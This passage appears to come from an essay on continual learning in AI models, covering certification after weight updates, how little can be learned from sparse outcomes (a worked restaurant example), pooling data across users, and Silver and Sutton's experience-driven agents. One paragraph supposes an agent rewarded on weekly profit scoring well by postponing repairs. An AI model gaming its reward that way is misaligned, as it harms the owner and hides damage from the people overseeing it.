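*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of its certification. Customers and outside reviewers have tested one exact set of weights, and their results may not apply after an update. This would be a problem even for a method that needed little data and caused no forgetting. A hospital, for instance, might reasonably prefer to keep the version it approved.

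### Jobs that cannot be rehearsed

Patel asks whether a model with enough practice on checkable tasks could give better advice than Lyndon Johnson could on winning a Senate seat in Texas in 1948, or build SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. These examples are too strict a test of general intelligence, because hardly any person could do either. They also show how little people can learn from a result. Johnson won his party's 1948 runoff by 87 votes, amid allegations of fraud, so almost the same campaign could easily have lost.

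The restaurant is a fairer test. Suppose weekly takings vary by about 10% through chance, and a new menu would raise them by 5%. If the owner compares n weeks before the change with n weeks after it, the standard error of the difference is 10% × √(2/n). She needs 32 weeks on each side to reduce this to 2.5%, half the size of the effect. One decision therefore takes more than a year, by which time the seasons and her staff will have changed. A computer with only the weekly takings would have the same limit.

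In practice she doesn't wait for the takings. She notices that the fish keeps coming back half eaten, or that the lunch customers stopped coming the week the roadworks began. She can learn more from one such observation than from months of accounts because she already understands how restaurants work.

This supports the laboratories' reply. A language model has also learned a lot about restaurants, and within a session it can learn from a remark about the fish. It no longer needs the score after each decision that it needed in training, so the sceptic's claim that a model needs an exact objective in use looks weak here. The better objections are that current models are bad at discovering rules from records, slow to correct early mistakes, and likely to lose what they have learned before the year is over. They also depend on someone to give them information such as the remark about the fish.

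Unlike an owner with only one restaurant, a model could advise thousands. If 1,000 of them made a similar change to their menus, the standard error of the average effect would be 10% × √(2/1,000), or about 0.45%, using one week of data from before the change and one from after, and assuming that chance affects each restaurant separately. A 5% improvement would be detectable almost at once. Patel thinks that by the end of 2027, models might improve mainly through what they learn from all their users in this way.

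The average may not apply to her restaurant, and she may not want her accounts to train a model that also advises the competitor across the street. But for many jobs that are unique to the worker, pooling could give the model plenty of similar examples. It would help less with elections, because there are fewer of them and voters change between them, and it would hardly help the first company to attempt something.

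### Agents that learn from their own experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want experience to become the main source of training data. As TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports, they propose that agents keep learning from their environment over a lifetime instead of starting again with each session. An agent's rewards would come from the effects of its actions in the world, not from people judging its answers in advance. For someone who wants to get fitter, they suggest signals such as heart rate, sleep and step count.

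A computer can calculate rewards like these, and they may be a better measure of whether advice worked than a rater's judgment. But somebody still has to choose the signals and decide how much each one counts. If an agent's reward were the restaurant's weekly profit, the agent could score well for months by postponing repairs. Silver and Sutton would use feedback from people to adjust the reward. The objective then wouldn't have to be right from the start, but people would have to notice the postponed repairs before the building was damaged.

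Their proposal does not reduce the need for data, since they expect experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". That is plausible for programming, where an agent can act millions of times a day, but one restaurant would provide only about 2,000 weekly results in forty years. An agent there would have to learn far more from each week than AlphaGo Zero learned from each game, or share what it learned with agents elsewhere.

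Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning new things. Keeping old skills is a different problem, and Oak Lab has yet to show that the same ideas solve it in a large model.

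Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Patel is more open to simulation and describes a speculative method called dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its current job and practises in it. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, it plays through dozens of imagined ones. Two hours of play is enough for it to learn how an Atari game responds to each move, but a model is much less likely to learn to simulate a restaurant's customers from a few months of accounts.
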